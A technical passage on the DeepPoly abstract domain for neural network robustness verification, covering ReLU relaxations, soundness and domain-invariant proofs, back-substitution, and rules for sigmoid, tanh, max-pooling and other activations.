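Setting $\lambda = 0$ for every unstable ReLU prevents this reversal. When the interval shrinks, the upper line moves down towards the ReLU graph, and the lower line stays at 0 or, once $l \ge 0$, becomes exact. Every line is then at least as tight as before, and the final bounds are too, by the result that Lyu and colleagues use.

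The switch between slopes also makes the bound jump. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, give a minimal example with a single adjustable weight $w$:

$$\max(0,\ x + w) + 1, \qquad x \in [-1,1].$$

The ReLU's input ranges over $[w-1,\ w+1]$. For $w$ between $-1$ and 0, the area rule sets $\lambda = 0$ and the lower bound is 1, which is exact. When $w$ is positive, the rule sets $\lambda = 1$ and the lower bound is $w$. The bound therefore drops from 1 at $w = 0$ to 0.01 at $w = 0.01$, although the true minimum is 1 at both points. It rises back to 1 at $w = 1$, where the ReLU becomes stable.

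A large network has many ReLUs at which this can happen. Jovanović and colleagues gradually shifted the first-layer weights of a five-layer MNIST network and tracked the lower bound of one output. CROWN's bound had more jumps than any other method's, which they attribute to its switching lower line. The bounds from interval propagation and DeepZ had none. DeepZ's lower line has slope $u/(u-l)$, which changes smoothly and reaches 0 or 1 exactly when the ReLU becomes stable.

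A fixed slope $\lambda$ doesn't remove every jump in the bound. With $\lambda = 0$ and $x \in [l,1]$, the lower bound on $\max(0,x) - x$ is $-1$ for every negative $l$, however close to 0, and becomes 0 when $l$ reaches 0. Jovanović and colleagues found that fixing $\lambda = 1$ similarly creates new jumps where the upper bound $u$ is 0.

A jump in the bound usually matters little when checking a finished network. It does more harm when the bound is part of the training loss, because gradient descent uses the local slope, which contains no information about a nearby jump. In the example above, a gradient step to raise the bound from a positive $w$ moves $w$ towards 1, away from the region $w \le 0$ where the bound is already 1. Jovanović and colleagues trained a convolutional MNIST network with interval propagation and again with CROWN, each time using the same method for certification. Interval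 propagation reached 86.8% certified robustness and CROWN 70.2%. They attribute CROWN's lower result to the jumps and to the complicated way its bounds depend on the weights.

Later work supports that diagnosis. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, average the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps in the loss. In one of their comparisons, this raised the certified accuracy of DeepPoly training from 90.04% to 91.88%, just above the 91.23% from ordinary interval training.

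## What must every abstract transformer preserve, and how is that proved?

DeepPoly's bounds can be loose, which can stop it from proving a true property, but they must not be false, because a false bound could let it prove a false property. Singh and colleagues therefore prove two statements about every abstract transformer. The first is soundness, which means that the new abstract element includes every point the operation can produce. The second is that the transformer preserves the domain invariant, which means that the new concrete bounds contain every value the new symbolic bounds allow.

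To state this precisely, consider the program line that computes $x_i$. Let $f$ be the function that takes the values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$ and appends the new one, so $f(x) = (x, g(x))$, where $g$ is a ReLU or a weighted sum, for instance. Write $T_f(S)$ for the set of all $f(x)$ with $x \in S$. If the abstract transformer turns the element $a$ into $a'$, the two obligations are

$$T_f(\gamma_{i-1}(a)) \subseteq \gamma_i(a') \qquad \text{(soundness)},$$

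$$\gamma_i(a') \subseteq [l'_1,u'_1] \times \dots \times [l'_i,u'_i] \qquad \text{(domain invariant)}.$$

The concretisation $\gamma$ depends only on the symbolic bounds, so a transformer is unsound if it makes one of them too tight. Making an interval too narrow violates the invariant instead. Neither condition requires precision, since an element whose bounds are all infinite satisfies both but cannot be used to prove anything about the network.

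### Only the new variable needs checking

The abstract transformer copies the entries for $x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}$, and none of those entries contains $x_i$. So a point $(x, x_i)$ lies in $\gamma_i(a')$ exactly when $x$ lies in $\gamma_{i-1}(a)$ and $x_i$ lies between its own two symbolic bounds. If $a$ already satisfies the invariant, what remains to prove is

$$a_i'^{\le}(x) \le g(x) \le a_i'^{\ge}(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in \gamma_{i-1}(a),$$

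$$l'_i \le x_i \le u'_i \quad \text{for all } (x, x_i) \in \gamma_i(a').$$

The top line concerns $g(x)$, the value the operation computes from $x$, while the bottom line concerns every $x_i$ that the symbolic bounds permit, including values that only the approximation adds. The two are easy to mix up, and the paper's warning about $\lambda = 1$ (below) is about this difference.

Both statements must hold for every abstract element $a$, so a single point in a single element is enough to refute soundness. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) have language models write new abstract transformers and then search for such counterexamples. One of their cases is HardSigmoid, which is 0 up to $x=-3$, rises in a straight line to 1 at $x=3$, and stays there. A model proposed the line joining the two ends of the graph over the input interval as both the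 lower and the upper bound. On $[-4,4]$ that line is $x/8 + 1/2$. At $x=3$ it gives 0.875, but the function's value is 1, so the proposed element excludes an actual output and the transformer is unsound.

### Why soundness depends on the domain invariant

For a ReLU, DeepPoly uses the stored bounds $l$ and $u$ to pick the case and, in the unstable case, to build the upper line. If those bounds are wrong, the lines can be wrong too.

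Suppose the entry for $x_3$ in the example network had the interval $[0,2]$ instead of $[-2,2]$. DeepPoly would then treat the ReLU as stable and record $x_5 = x_3$. On the input $(-1,-1)$, however, the network computes $x_3 = -2$ and $x_5 = 0$, which violates that equation. DeepPoly could then "prove" that $x_5 - x_3$ is always 0, although it is 2 on that input.

An upper end that is too small causes a similar error. If the interval for $x_3$ were $[-2,1]$ instead of $[-2,2]$, the upper line for $x_5$ would be $(x_3+2)/3$. At $x_3 = 2$ this line equals $4/3$, which is below the true output of 2.

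DeepPoly copies the symbolic bounds of a weighted sum from the network's weights, so wrong intervals cannot affect them. Therefore, only the ReLU's soundness proof assumes that the invariant already holds. Every operation must still preserve it, because a ReLU may come next.

### The proofs for ReLU

The unstable case rests on a lemma. For $l < 0 < u$, $l \le x \le u$ and $0 \le \lambda \le 1$,

$$\lambda x \;\le\; \max(0,x) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

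Both inequalities appeared in the derivation of the two ReLU lines. The right one relies on $x \ge l$ when $x$ is negative and on $x \le u$ otherwise. The left one, $\lambda x \le \max(0,x)$, holds for every real $x$, so it needs neither bound.

Now let $x_i \leftarrow \max(0, x_j)$, and take any point of $\gamma_{i-1}(a)$. By the domain invariant, $l_j \le x_j \le u_j$ at that point. Soundness follows in each of the three cases:

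- If $u_j \le 0$, then $x_j \le 0$ and the ReLU outputs 0. DeepPoly records $0 \le x_i \le 0$, which allows that value and no other.
- If $l_j \ge 0$, then $x_j \ge 0$ and the ReLU outputs $x_j$. DeepPoly records $x_j \le x_i \le x_j$, which is again exact.
- If $l_j < 0 < u_j$, the lemma applies with $x = x_j$, so the output lies between the two recorded lines.

Singh and colleagues remark at the end of their proof that the ReLU transformer loses precision only in the unstable case. For each $x_j$ strictly inside the interval, the recorded linear bounds then allow a range of values, although the ReLU has only one output.

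For the invariant, take any point of $\gamma_i(a')$. Here $x_i$ need not equal $\max(0,x_j)$. All that we know is that it lies between the recorded lines. In the always-off case this forces $x_i = 0$, which matches the recorded interval $[0,0]$. In the always-on case it forces $x_i = x_j$, so $x_i$ lies in $[l_j,u_j]$, the interval that DeepPoly copies over. In the unstable case,

$$x_i \ge \lambda x_j \ge \lambda l_j = l'_i, \qquad x_i \le \frac{u_j(x_j - l_j)}{u_j - l_j} \le \frac{u_j(u_j - l_j)}{u_j - l_j} = u_j = u'_i.$$

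Neither proof uses the area rule, so both hold for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the analyser can set a different $\lambda$ for each neuron.

### Why the lower concrete bound cannot be 0 when λ = 1

With $\lambda = 1$, DeepPoly stores the negative number $l'_i = l_j$ for the output of a ReLU, and Singh and colleagues warn against storing 0 instead. Take the earlier example of a ReLU with input range $[-1,3]$, written as $x_2 \leftarrow \max(0,x_1)$. DeepPoly records

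$$x_1 \le x_2 \le 0.75\,x_1 + 0.75.$$

The point $(-1,-1)$ therefore belongs to $\gamma_2(a)$, but it lies outside the box if the interval for $x_2$ is $[0,3]$. The proof above fails at the step $x_i \ge \lambda x_j \ge \lambda l_j$, which gives $-1$ and not 0.

Suppose the next step is a second ReLU, $x_3 \leftarrow \max(0,x_2)$. Because the interval for $x_2$ is $[0,3]$, DeepPoly treats this ReLU as always on and records $x_3 = x_2$. But the ReLU maps the point $(-1,-1)$ in $\gamma_2(a)$ to $(-1,-1,0)$, which violates $x_3 = x_2$. The inclusion $T_f(\gamma_2(a)) \subseteq \gamma_3(a')$ is therefore false, and the ReLU transformer is no longer sound.

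Two ReLUs in a row are unusual, but other steps also use the interval of a ReLU's output directly. Max-pooling often follows a ReLU, and back-substitution that stops early substitutes these intervals.

This still implies nothing false about the network. The lost point has $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = -1$, a pair the network never produces. On the input $-1$, it computes $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$, which the record $x_3 = x_2$ allows. So 0 is a correct bound on the ReLU's output, but not on the values the symbolic lines permit. Under the definition of $\gamma$ in the 2019 paper, a bound is judged only against the values those lines permit.

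### The affine abstract transformer is exact

For $x_i \leftarrow v + \sum_j w_j x_j$, DeepPoly sets both symbolic bounds to the weighted sum itself. The condition that $x_i$ lies between them is then an equation, and

$$
\begin{aligned}
T_f(\gamma_{i-1}(a)) &= \{(x, x_i) \mid x \in \gamma_{i-1}(a),\ x_i = v + \textstyle\sum_j w_j x_j\}\\
&= \gamma_i(a').
\end{aligned}
$$

The two sets are equal, which is stronger than the inclusion that soundness requires. The argument never mentions $l$ or $u$.

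Exactness here is relative to the element the step starts from. In the example network, the affine step for $x_7$ adds no error, but it doesn't remove the error from the two preceding ReLU approximations.

### Back-substitution preserves the invariant

For an affine neuron, it remains to prove that the interval is sound. Back-substitution produces a sequence of expressions $b_1, b_2, \dots$ ending in a constant, which is the neuron's concrete lower bound. We have to show that this constant is at most $x_i$ at every point of $\gamma_i(a')$. Singh and colleagues prove the stronger claim that every expression in the sequence is at most $x_i$ at each such point, by induction on the number of substitution steps.

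The first expression is the neuron's own symbolic lower bound, so $b_1(x) = a_i'^{\le}(x) \le x_i$ by the definition of $\gamma$.

For the induction step, suppose that $b_s(x) = v' + \sum_j w'_j x_j$ is at most $x_i$. Split each coefficient into its positive part and its negative part, at least one of which is zero:

$$b_s(x) = v' + \sum_j \Bigl(\underbrace{\max(0,w'_j)}_{\ge 0}\, x_j + \underbrace{\min(w'_j,0)}_{\le 0}\, x_j\Bigr).$$

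At a point of $\gamma_i(a')$, every earlier variable satisfies $a_j'^{\le}(x) \le x_j \le a_j'^{\ge}(x)$. Replacing $x_j$ by something smaller cannot raise a product whose coefficient is nonnegative, and replacing it by something larger cannot raise a product whose coefficient is nonpositive. Therefore

$$b_s(x) \;\ge\; v' + \sum_j \Bigl(\max(0,w'_j)\, a_j'^{\le}(x) + \min(w'_j,0)\, a_j'^{\ge}(x)\Bigr) = b_{s+1}(x),$$

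and so $b_{s+1}(x) \le b_s(x) \le x_i$.

Without the sign split, the bound from this step can be unsound. For $x_8 = x_5 - x_6$ in the example network, using the lower line for both variables would give $x_8 \ge 0 - 0 = 0$, but on the input $(1,-1)$ the network computes $x_5 = 0$, $x_6 = 2$ and $x_8 = -2$.

The correct sequence for the lower bound of $x_8$, evaluated on the input $(1,0)$, where the network computes $x_8 = 0$, is as follows:

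| Expression | Value on the input $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|
| $b_1 = x_5 - x_6$ | $0$ |
| $b_2 = -0.5\,x_4 - 1$ | $-1.5$ |
| $b_3 = -0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 - 1$ | $-1.5$ |
| $b_4 = -2$ | $-2$ |

The values at one fixed point never rise. The numerical bounds at successive layers can still rise or fall, as the previous section showed, because each comes from a different box of intervals.

Back-substitution ends because each round lowers the largest variable index in the expression. The first expression for $x_i$ contains only variables up to $x_{i-1}$, so it becomes a constant after at most $i-1$ rounds. A layered network takes far fewer. For $x_{11}$ the limit is ten rounds, but the lower bound becomes a constant after three and the upper bound after five.

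That last constant is $l'_i$, which is at most $x_i$ by induction. The proof for the upper bound is the same, with the two symbolic bounds swapped and the inequalities reversed.

The induction step replaces one variable at a time, so the order of replacement affects only how tight the result is, not whether it is valid. The proof also covers a backward pass that stops early at some expression $b_s$ and inserts stored intervals. This step uses $l_j \le x_j \le u_j$ for the remaining variables, which the domain invariant guarantees at every point of $\gamma_i(a')$. Stopping early therefore relies on the invariant for earlier variables in addition to the symbolic bounds, which are all that full back-substitution needs.

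### From single steps to the whole network

Suppose the network has $p$ inputs, $q$ hidden variables and $r$ output scores, and the input region $X$ is a box. To prove that every input in $X$ gets class $k$, the analysis processes all the hidden and output variables in order, then appends $r-1$ affine lines, one for each margin $N(x)_k - N(x)_j$ with $j \ne k$.

**Theorem.** If the concrete lower bound of every margin is positive, the network assigns class $k$ to every input in $X$.

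Fix any input $x \in X$. Let $F_i(x)$ be the list of the first $i$ values the program computes on $x$, and let $a_i$ be the abstract element over the first $i$ variables. We show by induction that, for every $i \ge p$, $F_i(x) \in \gamma_i(a_i)$ and $a_i$ satisfies the domain invariant.

At the start, the symbolic bounds of each input are the two ends of its interval, so $\gamma_p(a_p) = X$. This set contains $F_p(x) = x$ for every $x \in X$. The invariant also holds, because the box of concrete bounds is $X$.

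For the next variable, let $f$ be the operation that computes it. Then

$$F_i(x) = f(F_{i-1}(x)) \in T_f(\gamma_{i-1}(a_{i-1})) \subseteq \gamma_i(a_i).$$

The membership follows from the induction hypothesis, and the inclusion follows from soundness. The soundness proof for ReLU may use the invariant for $a_{i-1}$. The same step also establishes the invariant for $a_i$, so it is available in the next step.

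After the last margin is computed, the full list of computed values lies in the final concretisation, and by the invariant each margin is at least its concrete lower bound. If all these bounds are positive, then $N(x)_k > N(x)_j$ for every $j \neq k$. Since $x$ was an arbitrary point of $X$, this proves the theorem.

In the example network, $p = 2$, $q = 8$ and $r = 2$, so one margin line brings the total to 13 variables. The analysis takes eleven steps after the inputs. The seven affine steps are exact, and the ReLU step for $x_9$ is also exact because that ReLU is always on. Only the steps for $x_5$, $x_6$ and $x_{10}$ add points that the network cannot produce. The lower bound of $x_{13}$ is 1, so by the theorem the network assigns class 1 to every input in the square.

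Although the theorem assumes more, the proof uses only that $\gamma_p(a_p)$ contains $X$, so $X$ can have any shape that the starting box encloses. The proof also relies only on each abstract transformer meeting the two obligations, so it covers sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling if their transformers meet both. It assumes exact real arithmetic, so rounding errors need separate treatment.

### A second definition of concretisation

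Several later papers define $\gamma$ differently. Singh and colleagues in *ConstraintFlow*, and *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, which introduces the proof checker ProveSound, put the concrete bounds into the definition:

$$\hat\gamma_n(a) = \{x \in \mathbb{R}^n \mid a_i^{\le}(x) \le x_i \le a_i^{\ge}(x) \ \text{ and } \ l_i \le x_i \le u_i \ \text{ for all } i\}.$$

Gu and colleagues use it too. Call this the combined definition. Under it, the domain invariant is true automatically, since every point of $\hat\gamma_n(a)$ lies in the box by definition. The work doesn't disappear, though. It moves into soundness, which now requires four inequalities of the new variable instead of two:

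$$l'_i \le g(x) \le u'_i, \qquad a_i'^{\le}(x) \le g(x) \le a_i'^{\ge}(x) \qquad \text{for all } x \in \hat\gamma_{i-1}(a).$$

All four concern $g(x)$, the value that the operation computes. The interval no longer has to cover everything between the two symbolic lines.

The step that the 2019 paper forbids is therefore sound here. Let $x_i \leftarrow \max(0,x_j)$ be unstable, with $\lambda = 1$, $l'_i = 0$ and $u'_i = u_j$. Every point of $\hat\gamma_{i-1}(a)$ has $l_j \le x_j \le u_j$ by definition. Then $0 \le \max(0,x_j) \le u_j$, so the interval bounds hold, and the two linear bounds hold by the lemma.

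The counterexample with two ReLUs also no longer applies. When $x_1 \in [-1,3]$ and the interval for $x_2$ is $[0,3]$, the point $(-1,-1)$ is not in $\hat\gamma_2(a)$, because $x_2 = -1$ lies outside the interval. Every remaining point has $x_2 \ge 0$, so the record $x_3 = x_2$ is correct. Under the original rule, the interval for $x_2$ would be $[-1,3]$, and DeepPoly would have to approximate a ReLU that never changes its input.

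Under the combined definition, the concrete bound $x_2 \ge 0$ and the symbolic bound $x_2 \ge x_1$ both restrict the element. Together with the upper line, they enclose the exact triangle around the ReLU graph, which DeepPoly avoids because it requires two lower lines. In this example, the area falls from 2 to 1.5. The exponential growth does not return, because back-substitution still replaces $x_2$ by a single line. But a pass that runs to the inputs never uses the bound of 0, so an analysis benefits from that bound only if it also evaluates the expression at intermediate layers. This is why, in the reworked example network with $\lambda = 1$, the stored intervals gave $x_7 \ge 0$ while full substitution gave only $x_7 \ge -2$.

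Abstract transformers of this type are in circulation. The appendix of *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* includes a DeepPoly variant called SymPoly, which pairs a concrete lower bound of 0 with the lower line $\lambda x_j$ for an unspecified $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Its DeepPoly rule for the absolute value does something similar. For $x \in [-1,3]$, the rule records

$$x \le |x| \le 0.5\,x + 1.5, \qquad |x| \in [0,3].$$

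At $x=-1$, the lower line allows the value $-1$ but the interval does not, so this rule breaks the 2019 invariant, although it satisfies all four inequalities of the combined definition. BALANCE Cert, from the same appendix, keeps $l'_i = l_j$ whenever it uses the line $x_j$ for a ReLU, so it satisfies both definitions.

### Which parts of the proof change

Most of the earlier proofs carry over. The table lists where each ingredient comes from under the two definitions.

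| Proof step | Symbolic bounds only | Combined definition |
|---|---|---|
| The input of a ReLU lies in $[l_j,u_j]$ | Domain invariant | Definition of $\hat\gamma$ |
| The two lines enclose the ReLU | Lemma | Same lemma |
| The interval of a ReLU output is valid | Must cover all values between the lines | Must cover $\max(0,x_j)$ only |
| The affine symbolic bounds lose nothing | Equation | Same equation |
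| The interval of an affine neuron is valid | Induction, as proof of the invariant | Same induction, as part of soundness |
| Steps compose to the whole network | Soundness and invariant together | Soundness alone |

The affine transformer remains exact under the combined definition, though the proof is slightly longer because the new element also includes the constraint $l'_i \le x_i \le u'_i$. This constraint could in principle exclude values that can actually occur, but the induction shows that it excludes none.

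Singh and colleagues express that induction in *ConstraintFlow* as a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. For the lower bound it is $e \le n$, where $e$ is the current expression and $n$ is the neuron. Their checker confirms that the invariant holds before the first substitution (the base case) and that one more substitution keeps it true (the induction step). Together, these checks show that the result is correct if the loop ends, and the order of the indices still ensures that it does.

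DeepPoly's original rules are sound under both definitions. With $\lambda=1$, its ReLU rule stores $l'_i = l_j$, which is a lower bound on every value between the lines and therefore on the real output. The converse fails because 0 is a lower bound on the real output but not on every value between the lines.

The combined definition also justifies taking intervals from another source, such as interval propagation run alongside DeepPoly, and keeping the tighter bound for each neuron. The composition argument only requires that $F_i(x) \in \hat\gamma_i(a_i)$ for every $x \in X$. Tightening a stored interval to any range that is valid for the network on $X$ removes none of these values, so the theorem still holds, even though the new interval may exclude some values that the symbolic bounds allow.

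## How are sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling handled?

Sigmoid and tanh are not linear on any interval of positive width, so DeepPoly must always approximate them there. It can sometimes represent max-pooling exactly, but otherwise it uses a constant as the upper bound. The rules for all three functions meet the two proof obligations, although one of the published proofs needs correcting.

### The rule for S-shaped functions

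The sigmoid $\sigma(x) = e^x/(e^x+1)$ rises from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from $-1$ to 1. Singh and colleagues cover both with one rule, which applies to any twice-differentiable function $g$ that always increases, is convex (its slope grows) for $x \le 0$ and is concave (its slope shrinks) for $x > 0$.

Write $y = g(x)$, with $x$ in $[l,u]$. The concrete bounds of $y$ are $g(l)$ and $g(u)$. If $l = u$, both symbolic bounds are the constant $g(l)$. Otherwise the rule uses two slopes, that of the chord joining the ends of the curve and the smaller of the two end slopes:

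$$s = \frac{g(u)-g(l)}{u-l}, \qquad m = \min\bigl(g'(l),\, g'(u)\bigr).$$

The lower line always starts at the left end of the curve, $(l, g(l))$, and the upper line always finishes at the right end, $(u, g(u))$. Only the slopes depend on the case:

| Input interval | Slope of lower line | Slope of upper line |
|---|---|---|
| $l > 0$ | $s$ | $m$ |
| $u \le 0$ | $m$ | $s$ |
| $l \le 0 < u$ | $m$ | $m$ |

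When $l > 0$, the curve is concave on $[l, u]$, so its chord lies below it and serves as the lower line. The upper line has slope $m = g'(u)$, which makes it the tangent at the right end, and tangents of a concave curve lie above it. When $u \le 0$, the curve is convex, so the chord is the upper line and the tangent at the left end is the lower line.

If the interval contains 0 in its interior, the curve is convex below 0 and concave above it, so the chord may cross it. DeepPoly then gives both lines the slope $m$, the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two endpoints. The curve's slope is at least $m$ everywhere on the interval, so a line with slope $m$ that starts at the curve's left endpoint never rises above the curve.

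### The sigmoid on [−1, 2]

The ends of the curve are $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.2689$ and $\sigma(2) \approx 0.8808$. Since $\sigma'(x) = \sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, the end slopes are about 0.1966 and 0.1050, so $m \approx 0.1050$ and

$$0.1050\,x + 0.3739 \;\le\; y \;\le\; 0.1050\,x + 0.6708.$$

These are two parallel lines, 0.297 apart vertically. The lower line meets the curve at $x=-1$ and rises to 0.584 at $x=2$, well below the curve. The upper line is at 0.566 when $x=-1$, more than twice the height of the curve, and meets the curve at $x=2$. At $x=0$, the lines give bounds of 0.374 and 0.671 around the true value of 0.5.

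The chord, whose slope is 0.2040, would be neither an upper nor a lower bound here. At $x=0$ it is 0.473, below the curve's value of 0.5, and at $x=-0.9$ it is 0.2893, above the curve's value of 0.2891.

### Soundness

Take any point that the current abstract element allows. By the domain invariant, $l \le x \le u$ there.

For the chord with $l > 0$, set $t = (x-l)/(u-l)$, so that $x = (1-t)\,l + t\,u$. Concavity gives

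$$g(l) + s(x-l) = (1-t)\,g(l) + t\,g(u) \;\le\; g\bigl((1-t)\,l + t\,u\bigr) = g(x).$$

For $u \le 0$ convexity reverses the inequality, and the chord is an upper bound.

For the lines of slope $m$, recall that $g'$ first grows and then shrinks. Its smallest value on $[l,u]$ is therefore at one of the ends, so $g'(\xi) \ge m$ for every $\xi$ in the interval. Integrating from either end gives

$$g(x) = g(l) + \int_l^x g'(\xi)\,d\xi \;\ge\; g(l) + m(x-l),$$

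$$g(x) = g(u) - \int_x^u g'(\xi)\,d\xi \;\le\; g(u) + m(x-u).$$

This argument doesn't use the signs of $l$ and $u$, so lines of slope $m$ are valid in all three cases.

The appendix of *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* writes DeepPoly's sigmoid rule as code, but the rule as printed is unsound because it gives the derivative as $1-\sigma(x)$, without the factor $\sigma(x)$. On $[-1,2]$, this gives the upper line a slope of 0.1192. At $x=1.9$ the line is at 0.8689, just below the curve at 0.8699. ProveSound, the paper's automatic checker, was not run on this rule because the check may be undecidable for sigmoid and tanh.

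### The gap in the proof of the domain invariant

The domain invariant requires every value between the two lines to lie in $[g(l), g(u)]$. In their proof of Theorem 4.7, Singh and colleagues argue that $g(l) \le y \le g(u)$ because $x$ lies in $[l,u]$, $g$ is increasing and $y = g(x)$. But they cannot assume $y = g(x)$, because the new abstract element only places $y$ between the lines. In the example, it allows $y = 0.6$ at $x = 0$, where the sigmoid is 0.5.

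The theorem is still true, and the repair is short. Both slopes, $s$ and $m$, are positive because $g$ is increasing. The lower line is therefore lowest at $x=l$, where it equals $g(l)$, and the upper line is highest at $x=u$, where it equals $g(u)$. So every allowed $y$ satisfies

$$g(l) \;\le\; \text{lower line at } x \;\le\; y \;\le\; \text{upper line at } x \;\le\; g(u).$$

The printed proof doesn't use the lines, so it would also go through for rules that break the invariant. For example, the sigmoid is concave on $[1,3]$, so its tangent at the midpoint, $x=2$, is a valid upper line, and it leaves less area than DeepPoly's. But at $x=3$ the tangent reaches 0.986, above $\sigma(3) \approx 0.953$, so the interval $[\sigma(1),\sigma(3)]$ no longer contains every value the lines allow. The proof would be adequate under the combined definition of concretisation, where the interval only has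 to contain $g(x)$ itself.

### How tight the lines are

The slope $m$ comes from DeepZ. There, Singh and colleagues enclosed the curve between two parallel lines whatever the signs of $l$ and $u$, because a zonotope with one new noise symbol needs parallel sides. With slope $k$ the parallelogram has area

$$\bigl(g(u) - g(l) - k(u-l)\bigr)(u-l),$$

which shrinks as $k$ grows, and $m$ is the steepest slope at which neither line crosses the curve. When the interval lies on one side of 0, DeepPoly replaces one of these lines by the chord. The chord is a diagonal of the parallelogram, so this halves the area exactly.

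On intervals around 0, DeepPoly uses the same parallelogram as DeepZ, although its own domain doesn't require the two lines to be parallel. In the example, the lower line could have the steeper slope 0.1966, making it the tangent at $x=-1$. This tangent lies below the convex part of the curve. It also lies below the curve at $x=0$ and $x=2$, and therefore below the concave part between them. The steeper slope raises the lower line at $x=0$ from 0.374 to 0.466 but doesn't change the concrete bounds.

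The sigmoid is harder to bound tightly on wide intervals. On $[-5,5]$ its slope at each end is about 0.0066, so the lower line climbs only from 0.007 to 0.073, which is hardly better than a constant. A line that touches the curve near $x=-1.76$ and ends at $(5, 0.993)$ is also a valid lower bound. It is much higher on the right, but is at $-0.26$ at $x=-5$. Which line is better depends on what later neurons compute, as with the two lower lines of a ReLU.

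Several later verifiers choose the bounding lines differently. According to *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022), FROWN searches for them by gradient descent, and VeriNet minimises the area between them. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) uses automated algorithm configuration to choose them.

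### Max-pooling

For $y = \max_{j \in J} x_j$, DeepPoly compares the stored intervals and distinguishes two cases:

- If some $x_k$ has a lower bound $l_k$ above the upper bounds of all the other variables in $J$, it always wins. DeepPoly records $y = x_k$ with the interval $[l_k, u_k]$.
- Otherwise DeepPoly picks the $x_k$ with the largest $l_k$ and records $x_k \le y \le u_{\max}$, where $u_{\max}$ is the largest upper bound in the group. The interval is $[l_k, u_{\max}]$.

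Suppose the three variables in a max-pooling group have the intervals $[0.1, 0.4]$, $[0.5, 0.9]$ and $[-1, 0.3]$. The second variable is always the largest, so DeepPoly sets the output $y$ equal to it, with no loss of precision. If the third interval is $[-1, 1.2]$ instead, the second variable still has the largest lower bound, but the third may exceed it. DeepPoly then bounds $y$ below by the second variable and above by 1.2, which gives the interval $[0.5, 1.2]$.

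The max-pooling approximation is sound in both cases. If the lower bound of one input $x_k$ exceeds the upper bound of every other input, then $x_j \le u_j < l_k \le x_k$ for every $j \ne k$, so the maximum is $x_k$. Otherwise, the maximum is at least as large as each input, and at most $u_{\max}$ because the domain invariant limits every input to $u_{\max}$. The approximation also preserves the invariant. In the first case, $y$ has the same interval as $x_k$, and in the second, $l_k \le x_k \le y \le u_{\max}$. Any input would give a valid lower constraint on $y$, but choosing the one with the largest lower bound $l_k$ gives the best concrete bound.

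The comparison $u_j < l_k$ is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose one ReLU output in a group has the interval $[0,2]$ and the others are always off, with the interval $[0,0]$. The maximum is the one active output, but $0 < 0$ is false, so DeepPoly falls back on the constant 2. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* includes a rule that tests $u_j \le l_k$ and keeps this case exact.

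### What a constant upper bound loses

A constant contains no variables, so nothing can cancel against it, and back-substitution stops there for that neuron. Extend the example network by

$$z \leftarrow \max(x_3, x_4), \qquad w \leftarrow z - x_1.$$

Since $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$ and $x_4 = x_1 - x_2$, the true value of $z$ is $x_1 + |x_2|$, and $w = |x_2|$ ranges over $[0,1]$. Both pooled variables have the interval $[-2,2]$, so there is no clear winner. DeepPoly records $x_3 \le z \le 2$, breaking the tie in favour of $x_3$, and back-substitution gives

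$$w \;\ge\; x_3 - x_1 = x_2 \;\ge\; -1, \qquad w \;\le\; 2 - x_1 \;\le\; 3.$$

$x_1$ cancels in the lower bound but not in the upper bound, because using the constant 2 loses the fact that $z$ is large only when $x_1$ is.

One way to keep a symbolic upper bound is to rewrite the maximum with a ReLU, as $z = x_4 + \max(0,\, x_3 - x_4)$. Back-substitution bounds the difference $x_3 - x_4 = 2x_2$ by $[-2,2]$, and the upper ReLU line gives

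$$z \;\le\; x_4 + 0.5\,(x_3 - x_4) + 1 = 0.5\,x_3 + 0.5\,x_4 + 1 = x_1 + 1.$$

The upper bound is now $w \le 1$, which is the true maximum. But each difference needs its own backward pass, and a group of four variables needs three of these steps, whereas DeepPoly's rule only compares stored numbers.

### A recipe for other activation functions

Back-substitution never looks at an activation function itself, only at its lines. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) draws the conclusion that finding good linear bounds is the core problem of verification. To add a function $h$ to DeepPoly, one needs two things:

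1. Lines $L$ and $U$ with $L(x) \le h(x) \le U(x)$ for every $x$ in $[l,u]$.
2. Concrete bounds that contain both lines, for example $l' = \min(L(l), L(u))$ and $u' = \max(U(l), U(u))$.

The first condition is soundness, and the second is the domain invariant, since a line reaches its minimum and maximum over an interval at the endpoints. For ReLU and the S-shaped functions, the formulas for $l'$ and $u'$ give the same concrete bounds as DeepPoly.

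ELU, which equals $x$ for positive inputs and $e^x - 1$ otherwise, is easy to handle because it is convex everywhere. The chord is a valid upper line, and the tangent at $l$ is a valid lower line. Both have positive slope, so the output interval is $[h(l), h(u)]$. Gu and colleagues, who had GPT-5 write DeepPoly rules, obtained a different lower line, $y \ge x$, for input intervals around 0, with the same output interval. If $l=-1$, this line allows $y=-1$ at $x=-1$, but the interval's lower bound is ELU's value there, about $-0.63$. The rule is sound under the combined definition they use, but it breaks the 2019 invariant.

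Gu and colleagues' rule for GELU, $h(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$ with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, is worse because it wrongly treats GELU as monotonic and so also uses $h(l)$ and $h(u)$ as concrete bounds. GELU falls to about $-0.17$ near $x=-0.75$ and then rises. On $[-2,1]$ the rule gives the interval $[-0.05, 0.84]$, which excludes some actual outputs, so it is unsound under either definition. The lower line $0.5\,x$ is valid, and the recipe would set $l' = -1$ to match it. Gu and colleagues checked their smooth functions by hand because the solver behind ProveSound can't handle them. For piecewise functions such as HardSigmoid and HardSwish, ProveSound verified the DeepPoly rules in about two to three seconds each.

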